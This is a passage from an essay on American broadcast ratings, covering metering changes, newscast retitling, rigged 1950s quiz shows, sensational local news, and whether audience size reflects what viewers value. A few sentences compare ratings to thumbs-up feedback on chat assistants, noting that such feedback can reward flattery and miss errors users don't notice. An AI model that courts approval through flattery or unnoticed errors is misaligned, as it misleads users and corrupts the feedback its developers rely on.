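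With the new code, a station could also get credit from as little as one detection in a minute. A more sensitive system can detect listening that the old one missed, but it can also pick up a radio that someone across the room is ignoring. Ramaswamy and Kelly write that Nielsen had worked with the industry to update its definition of listening, partly because people were more often exposed to several media at once. So some of the increase may come from a broader definition of listening.

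Nielsen's field test compared one code with another, so it showed that the meters had detected more, but not whether people were paying attention. Nielsen could have investigated this by telephoning panellists just after their meters had detected only the new code and asking what they were listening to. Beville describes telephone surveys of this kind as the standard check on other methods. If the price per rating point stayed the same, advertisers would pay 15 per cent more for an audience they had already been reaching.

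### Leaving out the bad nights

Television networks have also raised their averages after measurement, by choosing which broadcasts to include. Suppose an evening newscast has a rating of 8 on four nights and 6 on the fifth. Its average for the week is

(8 + 8 + 8 + 8 + 6) ÷ 5 = 7.6.

If the network submits the fifth broadcast under a slightly different title, Nielsen's automated system treats it as a separate programme, so the average covers only the other four nights and is 8.

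NBC retitled *NBC Nightly News* as "NBC Nitely News" on the Friday before Memorial Day in 2017, when many Americans were away from home, so that night did not count toward its weekly rating. Adweek reports that NBC won the week on its four remaining nights, but that ABC would have won by 264,000 viewers if all five had counted. The following month NBC retitled the newscast for an entire week, although it was carrying ice hockey on only two of the evenings. ABC was carrying basketball on two others and planned to leave out only those two.

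NBC said that all three networks' newscasts had been rated on the same day only once that week, and that one night was not a fair comparison. This is a sensible reason to leave out some broadcasts, since a match can keep the news off the air in much of the country. But NBC was 21,000 viewers behind ABC for the season, so it had a strong interest in avoiding a bad week.

From the beginning of June until 24 July 2020, CBS retitled its evening newscast every Friday, usually the evening with the smallest audience. CBS said it had seen disruptions in viewing and the ratings needed to represent the audience. Adweek points out, however, that CBS hadn't retitled its Sunday programme *Face the Nation* between mid-March and mid-May, during the worst of the pandemic in the Northeast. In those weeks the programme had its largest average audience since at least the 1987–88 season. If CBS had wanted only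 to remove unrepresentative broadcasts, it should have removed those as well.

Retitling seems to have affected prestige more than what advertisers paid. Adweek says that networks still included the retitled broadcasts in their advertising deals, so advertisers would not necessarily have paid for viewers they didn't reach. The higher averages could still help a network attract advertisers.

### What the rating services detected and what they allowed

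Rating services acted quickly against outsiders who tampered with the sample. Nielsen removed the homes Sparger had targeted before they could affect the published ratings, then took him to court. Beville credited the industry's auditors with pushing the services to improve security, and believed this had virtually eliminated opportunities for tampering. Neither buyers nor sellers of advertising wanted ratings that anyone with a list of the sample homes' addresses could change.

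Hyping and retitling were much easier to detect, because stations advertised their contests and the altered titles appeared in Nielsen's lists, but rating services allowed both. Techdirt's *Comcast/NBC Caught Intentionally Misspelling Show Names To Help Hide Sagging Nielsen Ratings* describes retitling as an open secret that Nielsen seemed to approve of. Nielsen could have ended the practice with a simple table matching misspelt titles to real ones. The networks that benefited were also Nielsen's customers.

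Gaming is probably hardest to detect when someone pays a metered home that then watches a plausible amount of television. The meter records real viewing, so the data may not look unusual. An employee of the rating service who knows which homes have meters wouldn't need to follow a serviceman's car to find them.

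## Did the pursuit of ratings make programmes more sensational?

In the late 1950s, American television producers fixed quiz shows to make them more exciting, while the sponsor of one of the most popular shows tracked the audience for each contestant. Witnesses told Congress what they had done and why, so the pursuit of ratings almost certainly played a part. The evidence on local news is more mixed. Some stations gave more time to sensational stories over the years, but stations that reported carefully often kept their viewers better than less careful ones.

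### The quiz shows

Quiz shows with huge prizes took off in 1955, when the cosmetics company Revlon began sponsoring *The $64,000 Question*. Ordinary contestants answered difficult questions in soundproof booths, and guards escorted the questions from a bank vault. Revlon's profits rose sharply, and other companies wanted the same success. By 1958 the networks were airing 24 quiz shows in the evening, according to History Matters' *A Sop to the Public at Large*.

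The Department of Justice's *Deceptive Practices in Broadcasting Media* (1959), a report to President Eisenhower, describes two ways producers controlled quiz results. Some gave contestants the questions and answers beforehand. Others interviewed contestants at length to learn what they knew, then wrote questions that an appealing contestant could answer and a dull one could not. Under the second method, contestants might never realise that the result was being controlled.

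Herbert Stempel told Congress about his eight weeks on *Twenty-One*, a quiz show in which two contestants competed to reach 21 points. The producer, Dan Enright, came to his home the night before his first appearance in October 1956, went through a set of questions with him and supplied the answers he didn't know. Enright picked out an ill-fitting suit and a frayed shirt for him, because Stempel was to play a penniless former soldier working his way through college. He taught Stempel when to stutter, how to sigh into the microphone and how to pat his forehead. The staff refused to turn on the air conditioning in the booth, which made him sweat.

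In December Enright went to a blackboard and drew a line that rose and then levelled off. He told Stempel that they had reached a plateau and needed a new champion. The next day Stempel followed his instructions and lost to Charles Van Doren, a handsome young intellectual. One of the questions Enright told Stempel to miss was about *Marty*, a film Stempel had seen three times.

At Revlon, ratings directly influenced these decisions. George Abrams, who had run the company's advertising, testified that Revlon bought overnight telephone surveys of the audience for its two quiz shows and charted the results beside the contestants' names. Every week executives from Revlon and its advertising agency studied the charts with the producers, and Revlon made clear which contestants it wanted to keep, although its contract gave it very little say over how the shows were made. Abrams said that when the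 audience began to shrink, the shows needed more striking contestants and bigger prizes. He believed the producers had "resorted to rigging and fixing to save their property and satisfy the sponsor".

Abrams had an interest in blaming the producers, who had their own interest in blaming Revlon. Broadcasting (1959), a trade magazine, reported testimony by Steven Carlin, an executive producer, that Revlon wanted higher ratings and made no issue of how to get them. Abrams and Carlin disagreed about who was responsible for the fraud, but both described pressure to raise ratings. Robert Foreman, whose agency had worked for Revlon, said that the sponsor and producers usually got the winners they wanted.

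It is less certain that the shows needed fixing to be popular. According to PBS, Enright began supplying answers after the ratings for *Twenty-One* plummeted. Television Digest (1959) reported that Howard Felsher, a producer of *Tic-Tac-Dough*, admitted that about 75 per cent of its performances in 1958 were fixed. Antoinette Hillman, a *Dotto* contestant, testified that the show's picture puzzles were "hopeless" without help (History Matters, *A Make-Believe World*). A programme in which nobody can answer is unlikely to hold an audience for long. But producers could have set easier puzzles, and Enright also had a financial reason to control the results. Stempel said that the sponsor of *Twenty-One* provided about $10,000 a week for prizes and that Enright had to pay anything above that himself.

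The fraud raised ratings only while viewers believed the contests were honest. Television Academy's *Twenty One* reports that the audience for quiz shows had collapsed by October 1958, when a grand jury in New York was hearing evidence. Until then, the ratings had accurately counted people who were enjoying rigged contests. Similarly, when a user rates a chat assistant's answer with a thumbs-up, an error the user doesn't notice can't lower the score.

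Regulators had been slow to act. In December 1956, a contestant complained to the Federal Trade Commission about a show called *The Big Surprise*. The commission dropped the matter in May 1958, after the show had gone off the air and its executive producer had denied the allegations in a sworn statement. The commission's chairman later called its authority over quiz shows questionable. The Department of Justice thought regulators could deal with most of the abuses under existing law, but Congress made it a crime to fix a contest.

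The law of 13 September 1960, now in the U.S. Code as *Prohibited practices in contests of knowledge, skill, or chance* (2011), makes it illegal to give a contestant secret help, or persuade one to hold back, with the intent to deceive the public. It also forbids any other scheme to arrange the result, which probably covers writing questions around what a favoured contestant knows. The maximum penalty is a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. Sponsors and broadcasters are also liable if they had "reasonable ground for believing" that someone was fixing the contest, so a company now takes a legal risk if it demands higher ratings without asking how the producers plan to get them.

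The law against fixed quizzes did not make a large audience less valuable. The networks dropped their evening quiz shows, took more control over programmes from sponsors and filled much of the time with filmed series, many of them Westerns. Congress could ban fixed quizzes because the producers had falsely presented them as honest contests. That reason doesn't apply to a newscast that opens with a murder every night if everything it reports is true.

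### Did local news become more sensational?

Adams studied local newscasts at ten Pennsylvania stations in 1976 and found that they spent most of their news time on local public affairs, although critics complained that such programmes were full of sensational and human-interest stories. Slattery and Hakanen (1994), in *Trend*, repeated the study with a random sample of newscasts from the same ten stations in 1992. By then the stations were giving significantly more time to sensational and human-interest stories, and less to local government, politics and education.

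The stations were the same, so the change can't be due to comparing a serious station with a trashy one. But all ten had been competing for ratings in 1976 as well, so ratings alone don't explain why the news changed. Perhaps the spread of cable made it harder to keep viewers, and stations became more willing to try anything to attract them. The researchers also counted sensational and human-interest stories together, which matters because a report on a rescued dog may be trivial, but few people would object to it as they would to pictures of a body.

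Crime coverage has not grown every year. Researchers who examined local newscasts across the country in 1998 and 1999 found that stories about crime, courts and the law fell from 28 to 22 per cent of the total, according to Pew Research Center. Crime was still the most common subject.

The sweeps, when the size of local stations' audiences determines their advertising prices for months, offer a better test. If stations believe that sensational stories attract viewers, they should run more of them during sweeps. In *The effects of sweeps*, Abdul (1989) taped the last newscast of the evening at five Chicago stations, from Monday to Friday, in one randomly chosen sweeps week and one ordinary week. Two people timed every item. Abdul had predicted that the amounts of hard and soft news, the stations' shares and their ranking would all differ significantly between the two weeks. The results generally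 supported all three predictions.

However, Abdul predicted only that the amounts would change, not that soft news would increase during the sweeps. The study also compared only one sweeps week with one ordinary week, so a single big story could have changed the balance at all five stations. The Chicago results are therefore modest evidence that stations altered their news for the sweeps, and weaker evidence that they made it more sensational. In *Sensationalism in local TV news*, a study of the four main stations in Las Vegas, Sinner (2005) still described the question as a gap in the research.

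*Channeling Violence* (Hamilton, 1998) examines the economics of violent programmes in both entertainment and news, treating violence as a product that attracts viewers and sponsors. Sponsors matter because advertisers pay more for some viewers than for others, as the 1971 case of CBS's rural comedies illustrates. If the viewers they most want to reach enjoy violence, a broadcaster can make money from a violent programme that most of the public would rather not watch.

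### Better reporting and larger audiences

The largest body of evidence against the idea that sensation is the way to win viewers comes from the Project for Excellence in Journalism, a think tank affiliated with Columbia University's journalism school. From 1998 it taped local newscasts around the United States and graded each station from A to F on criteria that a group of local television journalists had chosen. A newscast scored well if it covered the whole community, concentrated on the important parts of a story, gave several points of view and used authoritative sources. The Project compared the grades with each station's Nielsen ratings over about three years.

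These grades measure how well a station reported, so they are only a rough guide to how sensational it was. A station could lose points for a dull report with one anonymous source, or gain them for a thorough investigation of a murder. So even if A stations do best, sensational stories may still attract viewers.

The first results were mixed. Pew Research Center's *Local TV News Project 1998* (1999), which covered 61 stations in 20 cities, found that the best stations were more likely to succeed commercially than to fail, and announced that quality sells. But it also found that the lowest-scoring stations were just as likely to succeed as the best ones, and acknowledged that "tabloid can sell too".

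The case for quality looked stronger after three years and 146 stations. *Time of Peril for TV News* (Rosenstiel, Gottlieb and Brady, 2000) reports that 64 per cent of stations graded A were gaining in the ratings, compared with about a third of those graded B, C or D and half of those graded F. Only a tenth of stations, about 15, earned an A, so the standard error of the 64 per cent figure is roughly 12 percentage points. The A stations' lead over the middle grades is probably not due to chance alone, but their lead over the F stations could easily be.

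Pew Research Center's *Local TV News Project 2000* (2000) shows the same pattern among the best and worst stations. Six of the ten best were gaining viewers, and so were six of the ten worst. Two of the other four good stations were holding steady, while the other four bad ones were all losing viewers. The Project concluded that making low-quality news was riskier. It also looked for habits that successful low-quality stations shared, and found only those that helped every station, such as running more long stories. Ten stations in each group are too few to be sure about the risk, but there is no sign in these figures that bad newscasts were less likely to gain viewers.

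The main result weakened in 2001, when B stations did better than A stations on household ratings for the first time, according to Pew Research Center's *Local TV News Project 2001* (2001). The Project had added other measures that year, and higher-graded stations did better on some of them. For example, 63 per cent of A and B stations had newscasts that kept or increased the audience from the programme before, compared with 27 per cent of C stations and 20 per cent of D stations. However, both F stations also increased their inherited audience.

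The added measures are reasonable, and advertisers care about them. But a researcher who tries several measures of success is more likely to find one that favours the expected answer. By 2001 the Project had also changed its definition of success. Because 77 per cent of that year's stations were losing viewers, it counted a station as successful if its ratings trend was better than average. Some of the successful A stations may have been losing viewers too, but more slowly than their competitors.

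Todd Belt and Marion Just, two of the project's researchers, published a more careful analysis in *The Local News Story* (2008), using 33,911 stories from 154 stations in 50 markets. They controlled for the time slot, the preceding programme, the network and the size of the market, all of which can affect a newscast's ratings regardless of its content. Newscasts with higher quality scores still had higher ratings. Pacific Standard's *Local News* adds that this was true in both the early and late evening, and for the opening story as well as the whole newscast. Belt and Just also found that covering elections as a horse race didn't build an audience.

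Their study is good evidence that a station could report well without losing viewers, but weaker evidence that a station with poor reporting would gain viewers by improving it.

### Cost and cause

John McManus, a former journalist who had closely studied three West Coast stations, believed that market pressure prevented local television from doing serious work. He challenged the Project's conclusions in a review. Michael Schudson and Danielle Haas took up his criticism and added two of their own in *Too Good to Be True?*, a column in the *Columbia Journalism Review*.

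McManus objected that the research counted the viewers good reporting attracted but not what the reporting cost. Suppose a newscast earns $10 million a year from advertising and costs $6 million to make. If better reporting raises the audience and revenue by 5 per cent but the cost by 15 per cent, the station earns an extra $500,000 and spends an extra $900,000. The manager would be right to reject the change, even knowing exactly how many viewers it would bring.

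The Project's own figures suggest that cost mattered. In 2000 more than half of the stories in the most popular time slot came from outside feeds or had pictures but no reporter, double the proportion in 1998. Only 36 of nearly 4,000 stories were original investigations. The Project thought the most obvious reason was that taking a story from a network or feed service is cheaper than sending out a team. Both good and bad stations were making these cuts, whether they were gaining or losing viewers.

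Schudson and Haas also suggested that higher ratings might be the cause rather than the result, because a station with a growing audience earns more and can spend some of the money on reporting. This could explain the Project's finding that 54 per cent of stations that had added staff had average or better ratings trends, compared with a third of the rest, which the Project took as a reason to hire. Belt and Just replied that their data showed no correlation between a station's resources and its ratings. Schudson and Haas pointed out that Belt and Just had written in the same article that "when ratings go down, budgets are contracted".

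They also suggested that stations might promote their best stories more heavily. A station that spends two months on an investigation will probably advertise it all week. If viewers then tune in because of the advertisements, the quality score and the rating will both be high, but a promoted report on a celebrity's divorce might have drawn just as many viewers. Controlling for time slot and network doesn't rule this out.

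Following the same stations over time helps a little, because a station's city and network usually stay the same while its reporting changes. The Project followed thirteen stations for three years. WCCO in Minneapolis improved and began to gain market share, while its competitor KARE, which the Project had cited in the first year as an example of serious news that was gaining viewers, declined in both quality and audience. But WABC in New York improved its reporting and lost viewers. These cases are too few to show whether better reporting attracts viewers, and even the two Minneapolis cases don't show whether the reporting or the audience changed first.

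WBBM in Chicago made a deliberate attempt at serious news with a late newscast featuring the journalist Carol Marin, which lasted eight and a half months. Many people in the industry took its failure as proof that viewers didn't want substance. The Project argued that the programme spent too long on a few subjects and rushed through the rest, with 27 per cent of its stories running for more than two minutes and nearly half lasting 30 seconds or less. Belt and Just blamed dark sets, bland graphics and too many talking heads. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers offered them after the programme had run into trouble. If they count a serious newscast's success as evidence that quality attracts viewers, but blame any failure on presentation, no result could count against their theory.

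### What news directors believed

If well-reported newscasts did attract more viewers, it is odd that so few stations made them. Belt and Just argued that news directors had misunderstood their audience. Journalists in local television change jobs so often that a mistaken belief about what viewers want can spread from newsroom to newsroom across the country. Belt told Pacific Standard that news directors were "trapped in this cycle of what they think they know".

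Consultants probably helped spread such beliefs. In the Project's 2001 survey of 118 news directors, 52 per cent said their consultants encouraged particular kinds of news, usually soft subjects such as health and consumer advice. Another 19 per cent said consultants discouraged some subjects, most often sport but also politics and local business. More than half described the advice as mostly or entirely general, so a station in Tampa and one in Denver might have been following the same advice even if their viewers wanted different things.

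Schudson and Haas found this the most convincing part of the argument. A rating measures how many people watched, but news directors have to judge why they watched, and they can get that wrong for years. A half-hour newscast is especially easy to misjudge because its rating reflects the weather, the presenters and the drama that came before it, as well as the murder story that opened it.

McManus's explanation is that crime stories are cheap to cover, which could be true without anyone being mistaken. The police supply the facts, and a camera crew can film the scene in a few minutes. If a cheap newscast draws nearly as many viewers as an expensive one, a profit-minded manager will choose the cheap one. Competing stations are unlikely to have all ignored an easy profit for years, so cost is probably a large part of the answer. But only a tenth of stations earned an A, so managers had few examples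 to learn from.

Timing may also reconcile the two sides. The Project measured ratings trends over about three years, while a station sets its prices by four-week sweeps. A frightening series on contaminated food could raise the audience in February but leave some viewers feeling cheated, so fewer of them watched the following year. A manager comparing one sweep with the last would see the gain but have trouble tracing the later loss to the series. A short A/B test of a chat assistant has the same weakness if users enjoy flattery at first and only later distrust it.

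The research seems to have changed little on air. People in the news industry generally responded well to it, according to Pacific Standard, and Just had heard from a couple of people who were trying to follow its recommendations. TV Technology's *News You Can Lose* was less kind, joking that it might have opened its own story with "News Directors Shrug At Ambiguous Study". Just saw no great change in newscasts from 2005. In New York, coverage of celebrities had more than doubled between 1998 and 2001, while the city's late newscasts were losing viewers faster than 78 per cent of those in the other large markets surveyed. The Project blamed the celebrity coverage for the loss, but stations that were already losing viewers may have turned to celebrities to win them back.

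## Did a large audience mean that people valued the programme?

A large audience didn't show how much people valued a programme. Broadcasters usually answered their critics by pointing to the audience. Nobody has to watch television, and changing the channel is easy, so if 20 million people watch a western every week, it seems odd to claim that they don't want it. But viewers can choose only from what is on, and someone who loves a programme adds no more to its rating than someone half asleep in front of it.

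### The case for counting viewers

Robert Sarnoff, the chairman of NBC, defended ratings in the early 1960s at hearings of the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses American broadcasters. Time reports that he called the television dial "America's most ubiquitous and frequently used voting machine". Economists call evidence from what people choose to do revealed preference, as distinct from stated preference, which is what people say they want.

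Beville, then a vice president of NBC, told the same hearings about a test in Pittsburgh. A large majority of the people interviewed said they craved opera, philosophy lectures and similar programmes, but almost none of them had watched the opera and philosophy lectures that Pittsburgh stations broadcast that week.

The test is good evidence that surveys can badly overstate the demand for culture, probably because people like to sound cultured. It is weaker evidence that nobody in Pittsburgh wanted opera. The broadcast may have been poor or shown at an awkward time. People may also want opera to be available without wanting to watch it that evening. Wildman and Owen, in *Program Competition, Diversity, and Multichannel Bundling in the New Video Industry*, cite a similar point by the economist Alfred Kahn about passenger railways. Ticket sales don't measure how much people who rarely travel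 value being able to take a train if they need one.

Beville defended ratings more fully in his book. In the spring of 1984, American public television was offering live opera, ballet, symphony concerts and the best of the BBC's drama, and its average share was 3 per cent. Two cable networks devoted to quality programmes had closed after less than a year. Commercial networks and independent stations still had close to 90 per cent of all viewing. Beville thought the critics were really objecting to popular taste, and that they would happily take away the programmes workers enjoyed as long as they got the ones they liked themselves. He also noticed that they rarely attacked radio ratings, which had the same influence on stations' income and managers' jobs.

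His other question was what would replace ratings. When sponsors controlled programmes, they could keep one on the air just because they liked it. The Firestone tyre company sponsored a programme of semi-classical music on NBC on Monday evenings. Beville called its ratings abysmally low. In 1954 NBC proposed moving it to Sunday afternoon. A member of the Firestone family objected that "everyone is playing polo on Sunday afternoon", and the company took the programme to ABC, where it kept its Monday slot for three more years.

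Beville knew of no other proposed feedback system that could replace ratings. As a network executive he had every reason to defend them, but his point is still hard to answer. Anyone who wants broadcasters to ignore audience size has to say whose taste they should follow instead, and the Firestones' example is not encouraging.

### Choosing from a limited range

The best-known reply came from Newton Minow, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, before those hearings. In *Television and the Public Interest*, a speech to the National Association of Broadcasters, Minow (1961) invited station owners to watch their own stations from morning until sign-off and predicted that they would see "a vast wasteland". He objected that a rating is at best an indication of "how many people saw what you gave them", though he did not complain that ratings were inaccurate. Ratings did not measure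 how strongly people had reacted, or what they would have watched if they'd had half a dozen more choices.

For the coming season, the networks had tentatively filled 59 of their 73½ evening hours with action and adventure, situation comedy, variety, quizzes and films. Viewers who wanted something else had few chances to show it by changing the channel.

Minow conceded that more people would pick a western than a symphony. But he argued that the public has many interests, and that broadcasters neglect some of them if they constantly give the whole country the most popular one.

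Minow also argued that people may freely choose one thing and be better served by another. If parents, teachers and ministers followed the ratings, he said, children would live on ice cream and school holidays and never go to Sunday school. Newspaper publishers knew that the comics were almost always their most popular feature, but they still put the news on the front page. Broadcasters could test his first argument by offering a wider range of programmes and seeing what people watched. They couldn't test this one with audience figures, because he was rejecting popularity as the standard.

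Beville's figures for public television count against the first argument. Viewers had more choice in 1984 than in 1961, and most stayed with commercial programmes. However, an average share of 3 per cent could come from a few people who watched little else, or from a large part of the public who watched occasionally. In the second case, many people would have missed public television if it had closed.

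### Why three stations may show the same thing

In 1952 the economist Peter Steiner showed how competition for the largest audience could leave many people with nothing they wanted to watch. Wildman and Owen explain his model.

Suppose that 70 per cent of viewers want programmes of type A, 20 per cent want type B and 10 per cent want type C. Viewers watch only the type they want, stations showing the same type split its audience equally, and advertisers pay the same amount for every viewer. If there are three competing stations, each can choose between

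- a third of the audience for A, which is 70 ÷ 3, or about 23 per cent of all viewers;
- the whole audience for B, which is 20 per cent;
- the whole audience for C, which is 10 per cent.

All three stations therefore show A, and the other 30 per cent of viewers switch off. A perfectly accurate rating service would report three equally popular programmes of type A and no audience for B or C, since no station had broadcast them. A programme director could easily conclude that nobody wanted B or C.

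A single owner of all three stations would gain nothing by dividing the audience for A. That owner would broadcast A, B and C and reach everyone, if each audience brought in enough advertising to pay for its programme. Steiner concluded that a monopoly might serve radio listeners better than competition.

Adding stations helps, but slowly. A fourth station would choose B, because 20 per cent is more than a quarter of the audience for A. The fifth, sixth and seventh would all do better by showing A. An eighth could get 10 per cent with any of the three types, and C would be certain to appear only with ten stations. Minow's half-dozen additional choices would have brought the three networks to nine, one short of that number.

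Economists have found several weaknesses in the model. Anderson and Coate (1999), in *Market Provision of Broadcasting*, illustrate the model with a radio market in which three-quarters of listeners like country music and a quarter like talk. Two competing stations might both play country, because half of the country audience is larger than the whole talk audience. But they object that such models fix the amount of advertising and the price per viewer in advance, although a station's choice of programme depends on both. In the earlier example, if advertisers paid a quarter more for viewers who like B, those viewers would be worth as much as 25 per cent of the audience at the ordinary price, and one of the three stations would switch to B.

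Steiner also treated all programmes of one type as interchangeable. Someone who likes westerns may be glad to have three to choose from, so the second and third are not entirely wasted.

The case for monopoly depends on viewers refusing to watch their second choice. If people who prefer B or C will watch A when nothing better is on, a single owner can show A on one channel, reach everybody and save the cost of the other two programmes. Three competing stations would also all show A, each with a third of the public. The ratings would look even better than before because every viewer would be watching A, but 30 per cent of them would rather watch something else. People who switch on the set first and then look for the least bad programme behave much like this, so their viewing is poor evidence of what they value.

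More channels can also make some people worse off. Wildman and Owen imagine that some of a broadcast programme's viewers leave it for a video cassette they like better. With a smaller audience, the programme will probably decline in quality and may go off the air. The people who preferred it may then lose more than the others gain. *Is Having More Channels Really Better?*, which models competition between commercial broadcasters, similarly finds that a market with more competitors may offer lower-quality programmes and does not necessarily leave viewers better off. Minow was right that a rating can't show what people would choose from a wider range, but they might not always be happier with more choice.

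### How much viewers cared

Steiner's model includes viewers' favourite types of programme but not how much they like them. *Television Programming, Monopolistic Competition, and Welfare* (Spence and Owen, 1977) accounts for this by considering what viewers would be willing to pay.

Suppose that 10 million people would each pay 10 cents to see a comedy, and 1 million would each pay $2 to see a play. The comedy is worth $1 million to its viewers and the play $2 million. If each costs $300,000 to make and advertisers pay 5 cents a viewer, the comedy brings in $500,000 and the play $50,000. A commercial station will make the comedy and turn down the play, although viewers as a whole value the play twice as much.

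According to Wildman and Owen, this bias affects programmes with small audiences, programmes whose viewers feel strongly about them, and expensive programmes. It is smaller when viewers pay directly, because a station can then earn more from people who care more. But willingness to pay also depends on income. A rich viewer's $2 may represent less enthusiasm than a poor viewer's 10 cents, so price is also an imperfect measure of how much people care.

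Free television has no price. In his preface to *Rating the Audience* (Balnaves, O'Regan and Goldsmith, 2011), Jonathan Levy, an economist at the Federal Communications Commission, writes that the size and make-up of the audience are the main evidence of how much viewers value a free programme, and that the schedule viewers would like best may well differ from the most profitable one. Like audience size, a thumbs-up on a chat assistant's answer doesn't distinguish mild pleasure from delight, since a user clicks once in either case.

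Some people in a television audience were hardly watching. In 1974 the Canadian industry's ratings organisation studied viewers in three cities and sorted them by how closely they followed the programme. Beville reports that 55 per cent were paying attention, 18 per cent were noticing it, 7 per cent were merely in the room, and 20 per cent were only aware that the set was on.

### Asking people what they liked

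Researchers could also ask people directly what they thought of a programme. Robert Silvey, who set up the BBC's listener research in 1936, measured the size of an audience separately from its opinion. His interviewers asked people what they had heard the day before, and a panel of listeners gave marks to the programmes they had heard. The BBC converted the marks into an appreciation index from 0 to 100. Balnaves and colleagues call the two measures Silvey's barometer and thermometer. The BBC was funded by a licence fee and did not sell airtime, so it could use the index to defend a programme that few people heard but most of them enjoyed.

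A programme with a small audience can get a high index more easily, because people who dislike opera, for example, don't listen to it and so don't give it low marks. The index also doesn't solve Spence and Owen's problem. Suppose that 1 per cent of the public give an opera 90 out of 100 and 20 per cent give a comedy 65. If the broadcaster multiplies each audience by its score, the comedy's total is still more than fourteen times the opera's. Even if the opera's listeners cared twenty times as much as the comedy's, a scale that stops at 100 couldn't show it.

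The longest-running American measure of how much people liked programmes was TvQ, which Henry Brenner's Home Testing Institute started in 1958. It grew out of George Gallup's surveys of film stars' popularity. By the 1980s its operators posted about 3,500 forms to 1,200 households for each survey and got usable answers from about 1,200 people. Respondents said whether they knew each programme and, if they did, rated it on a five-point scale from "one of my favorites" to "poor".

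Networks used TvQ mainly where they expected it to differ from the ratings. A new programme might have a low rating because few people had come across it, but a high score among those who had. An old favourite might keep its rating because people watched out of habit, even after its score had begun to fall. In both cases the score could supplement the rating as an early sign of change. Advertising agencies and companies that sold programmes to stations also used TvQ, and producers used a version that scored performers when casting.

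#### Useful programmes and popular ones

Beville believed that programmes with high ratings usually got high scores for how much people liked them too. If so, a broadcaster would often make the same decision using either measure. But the answer also depends on what researchers ask, as Arbitron found in a study that the Corporation for Public Broadcasting helped fund. In November 1981, more than 2,800 people in 20 cities kept a diary for a week and scored each programme on four scales, for how entertaining, informative, useful and different from other programmes it was.

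The programmes that people found most entertaining were the most likely to have large audiences. Public television had only a small share, but it had eight of the ten regular programmes that viewers found most informative and eight of the ten they found most useful. Viewers rated *Wall Street Week* highly on both scales. These scores came from people who had chosen to watch, so a typical viewer of a popular comedy might have found *Wall Street Week* neither useful nor interesting. Even so, a broadcaster who judged programmes by audience size would select mostly for entertainment.

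Television Audience Assessment, a non-profit company founded in 1980 with money from the Markle Foundation, made the most thorough attempt to set up a regular service that asked viewers what they thought of programmes. In 1982 it recruited 3,000 people, including many cable subscribers, in Kansas City and in the Hartford and New Britain area of Connecticut. They filled in a form every evening for two weeks, rating each programme from 1 to 10 on how much attention they had given it, how much it had moved them, how much they had learned and whether it was worth remembering.

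The company calculated an appeal index, which measured how much people had enjoyed a programme, and an impact index, which measured how far it had involved or stimulated them. A pleasant comedy could score well on appeal and badly on impact. The company published scores for more than 300 programmes.

The study had its own sampling problem. About 2,280 people returned enough forms to be counted, or 34.5 per cent of all eligible households by Beville's figures. The questions may also have changed how people watched, because participants said they were more attentive and more critical than usual. About 10 per cent said they had watched at least one programme for the first time because they saw it in the company's channel guide.

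### Why none of these measures became a currency

Television Audience Assessment ran one more study, of daytime viewing, in November 1985. It failed to find enough customers for a regular service and closed in mid-1986. Its president, Rolf Wulfsberg, later said, "We had a difficult time convincing people of its commercial relevance."

Other attempts ended much the same way. From 1979 R. D. Percy and Company had viewers in 200 Seattle homes press buttons marked "excellent", "funny", "boring" or "dumb" as they watched, but too few advertisers or broadcasters wanted the results. Arbitron designed its four scales to suit public television, but public stations either did not want them or could not afford them. TvQ survived, but as a supplement to the ratings.

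Beville thought that a new measure could succeed only if advertising agencies required it when they bought time. If they did, he wrote, stations and networks would rush to supply it. Agencies were used to buying audiences by age and sex, and they could compare those figures with the census, but they had no similar count of people who found a programme moving. They also doubted that untested scores could predict anything useful, and many researchers trusted a record of what people had watched more than people's opinions of it. The Pittsburgh test is a fair reason for that distrust, although asking people about a programme they have just seen is less likely to mislead than asking whether they want opera.

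Advertisers had some reason to care whether viewers were involved. The research company Burke found in 1981 that 8 per cent of people who had chosen the programme they were watching could recall the last commercial, compared with 4 per cent of those who hadn't. The Newspaper Advertising Bureau, which commissioned the survey, was competing with television for advertisers, so it would have welcomed evidence that many viewers ignored commercials. But if the difference is real, two audiences of the same size could be worth very different amounts to an advertiser.

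The people who wanted these measures also disagreed about what to measure. Some wanted to know what viewers bought, and others wanted to know how much viewers enjoyed a programme or what they learned from it. If there had been several scores, a buyer and a seller would each have preferred the one that suited them. Everyone, however, understood what it meant for a set to be tuned to a channel.

The networks also researched how much people liked programmes, for their own use. They tested pilot episodes with invited audiences, in discussion groups and over cable systems. According to Beville, they spent about as much each year on this research as on ratings. They evidently believed that people's opinions could help them choose programmes, but they mostly used those opinions to predict which programmes would draw an audience, and judged the programmes they chose by their ratings.

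### Were heavy viewers satisfied?

Robert Kubey and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi gave people pagers that went off at random moments of the day. Each time, the participants wrote down what they were doing and how they felt. People who watched television for more than four hours a day reported enjoying it less than people who watched for under two hours. If time spent watching were a good measure of value, the people who watched most should have enjoyed it at least as much as anyone else.

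This doesn't prove that long hours of television made viewing less enjoyable, because heavy viewers may have been lonelier or more bored to begin with. A defender of revealed preference could accept the finding and point out that these viewers kept choosing to watch, but their choice shows only that television was better than their alternatives that evening, which may have been very poor.

Many people also seem not to have known how much television they watched. In a national poll in May 1982, people estimated that they spent about 2 hours 50 minutes of their leisure time a day watching it, while Nielsen's figure for people aged 12 and over was about four hours. Beville thought that poor memory explained some of the gap, and suggested that people also left out the time when the set was on while they cooked, ate, sewed or ironed. A broadcaster could count people as part of its audience during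 those hours even though they didn't think of themselves as watching.

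## Which reforms of broadcast ratings worked?

Outside audits were the most successful reform, making American ratings more careful and better documented. Attempts to stop hyping, in which stations inflated their audiences during ratings periods, achieved less because stations resisted the remedies most likely to work and buyers ignored the rest. Neither reform changed the reason broadcasters wanted large audiences. Countries that paid for television differently got somewhat different programmes, but American stations often evaded a law requiring them to educate children.

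### How the industry came to accept audits

Broadcasters complained about ratings for years before anyone checked them. In July 1950 Stanley Breyer, who managed a San Francisco radio station, bought a full-page advertisement in a trade magazine to propose a test of whether Hooper or its competitor Pulse measured radio audiences accurately. The National Association of Broadcasters set up a committee to plan a study, which would have cost $140,000, but nobody carried it out. The Advertising Research Foundation started its own inquiry in 1952 but only published recommended standards. According to Beville, broadcasters then turned to Congress.

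In March 1960 Oren Harris, chair of the House commerce committee, asked the American Statistical Association to examine the rating services' methods. The association's committee, led by William Madow, reported in 1961 and called for more basic testing of those methods. Beville lists the Madow committee's work among the investigations that support small national samples, so it did not support the view that 1,200 homes could never represent the country.

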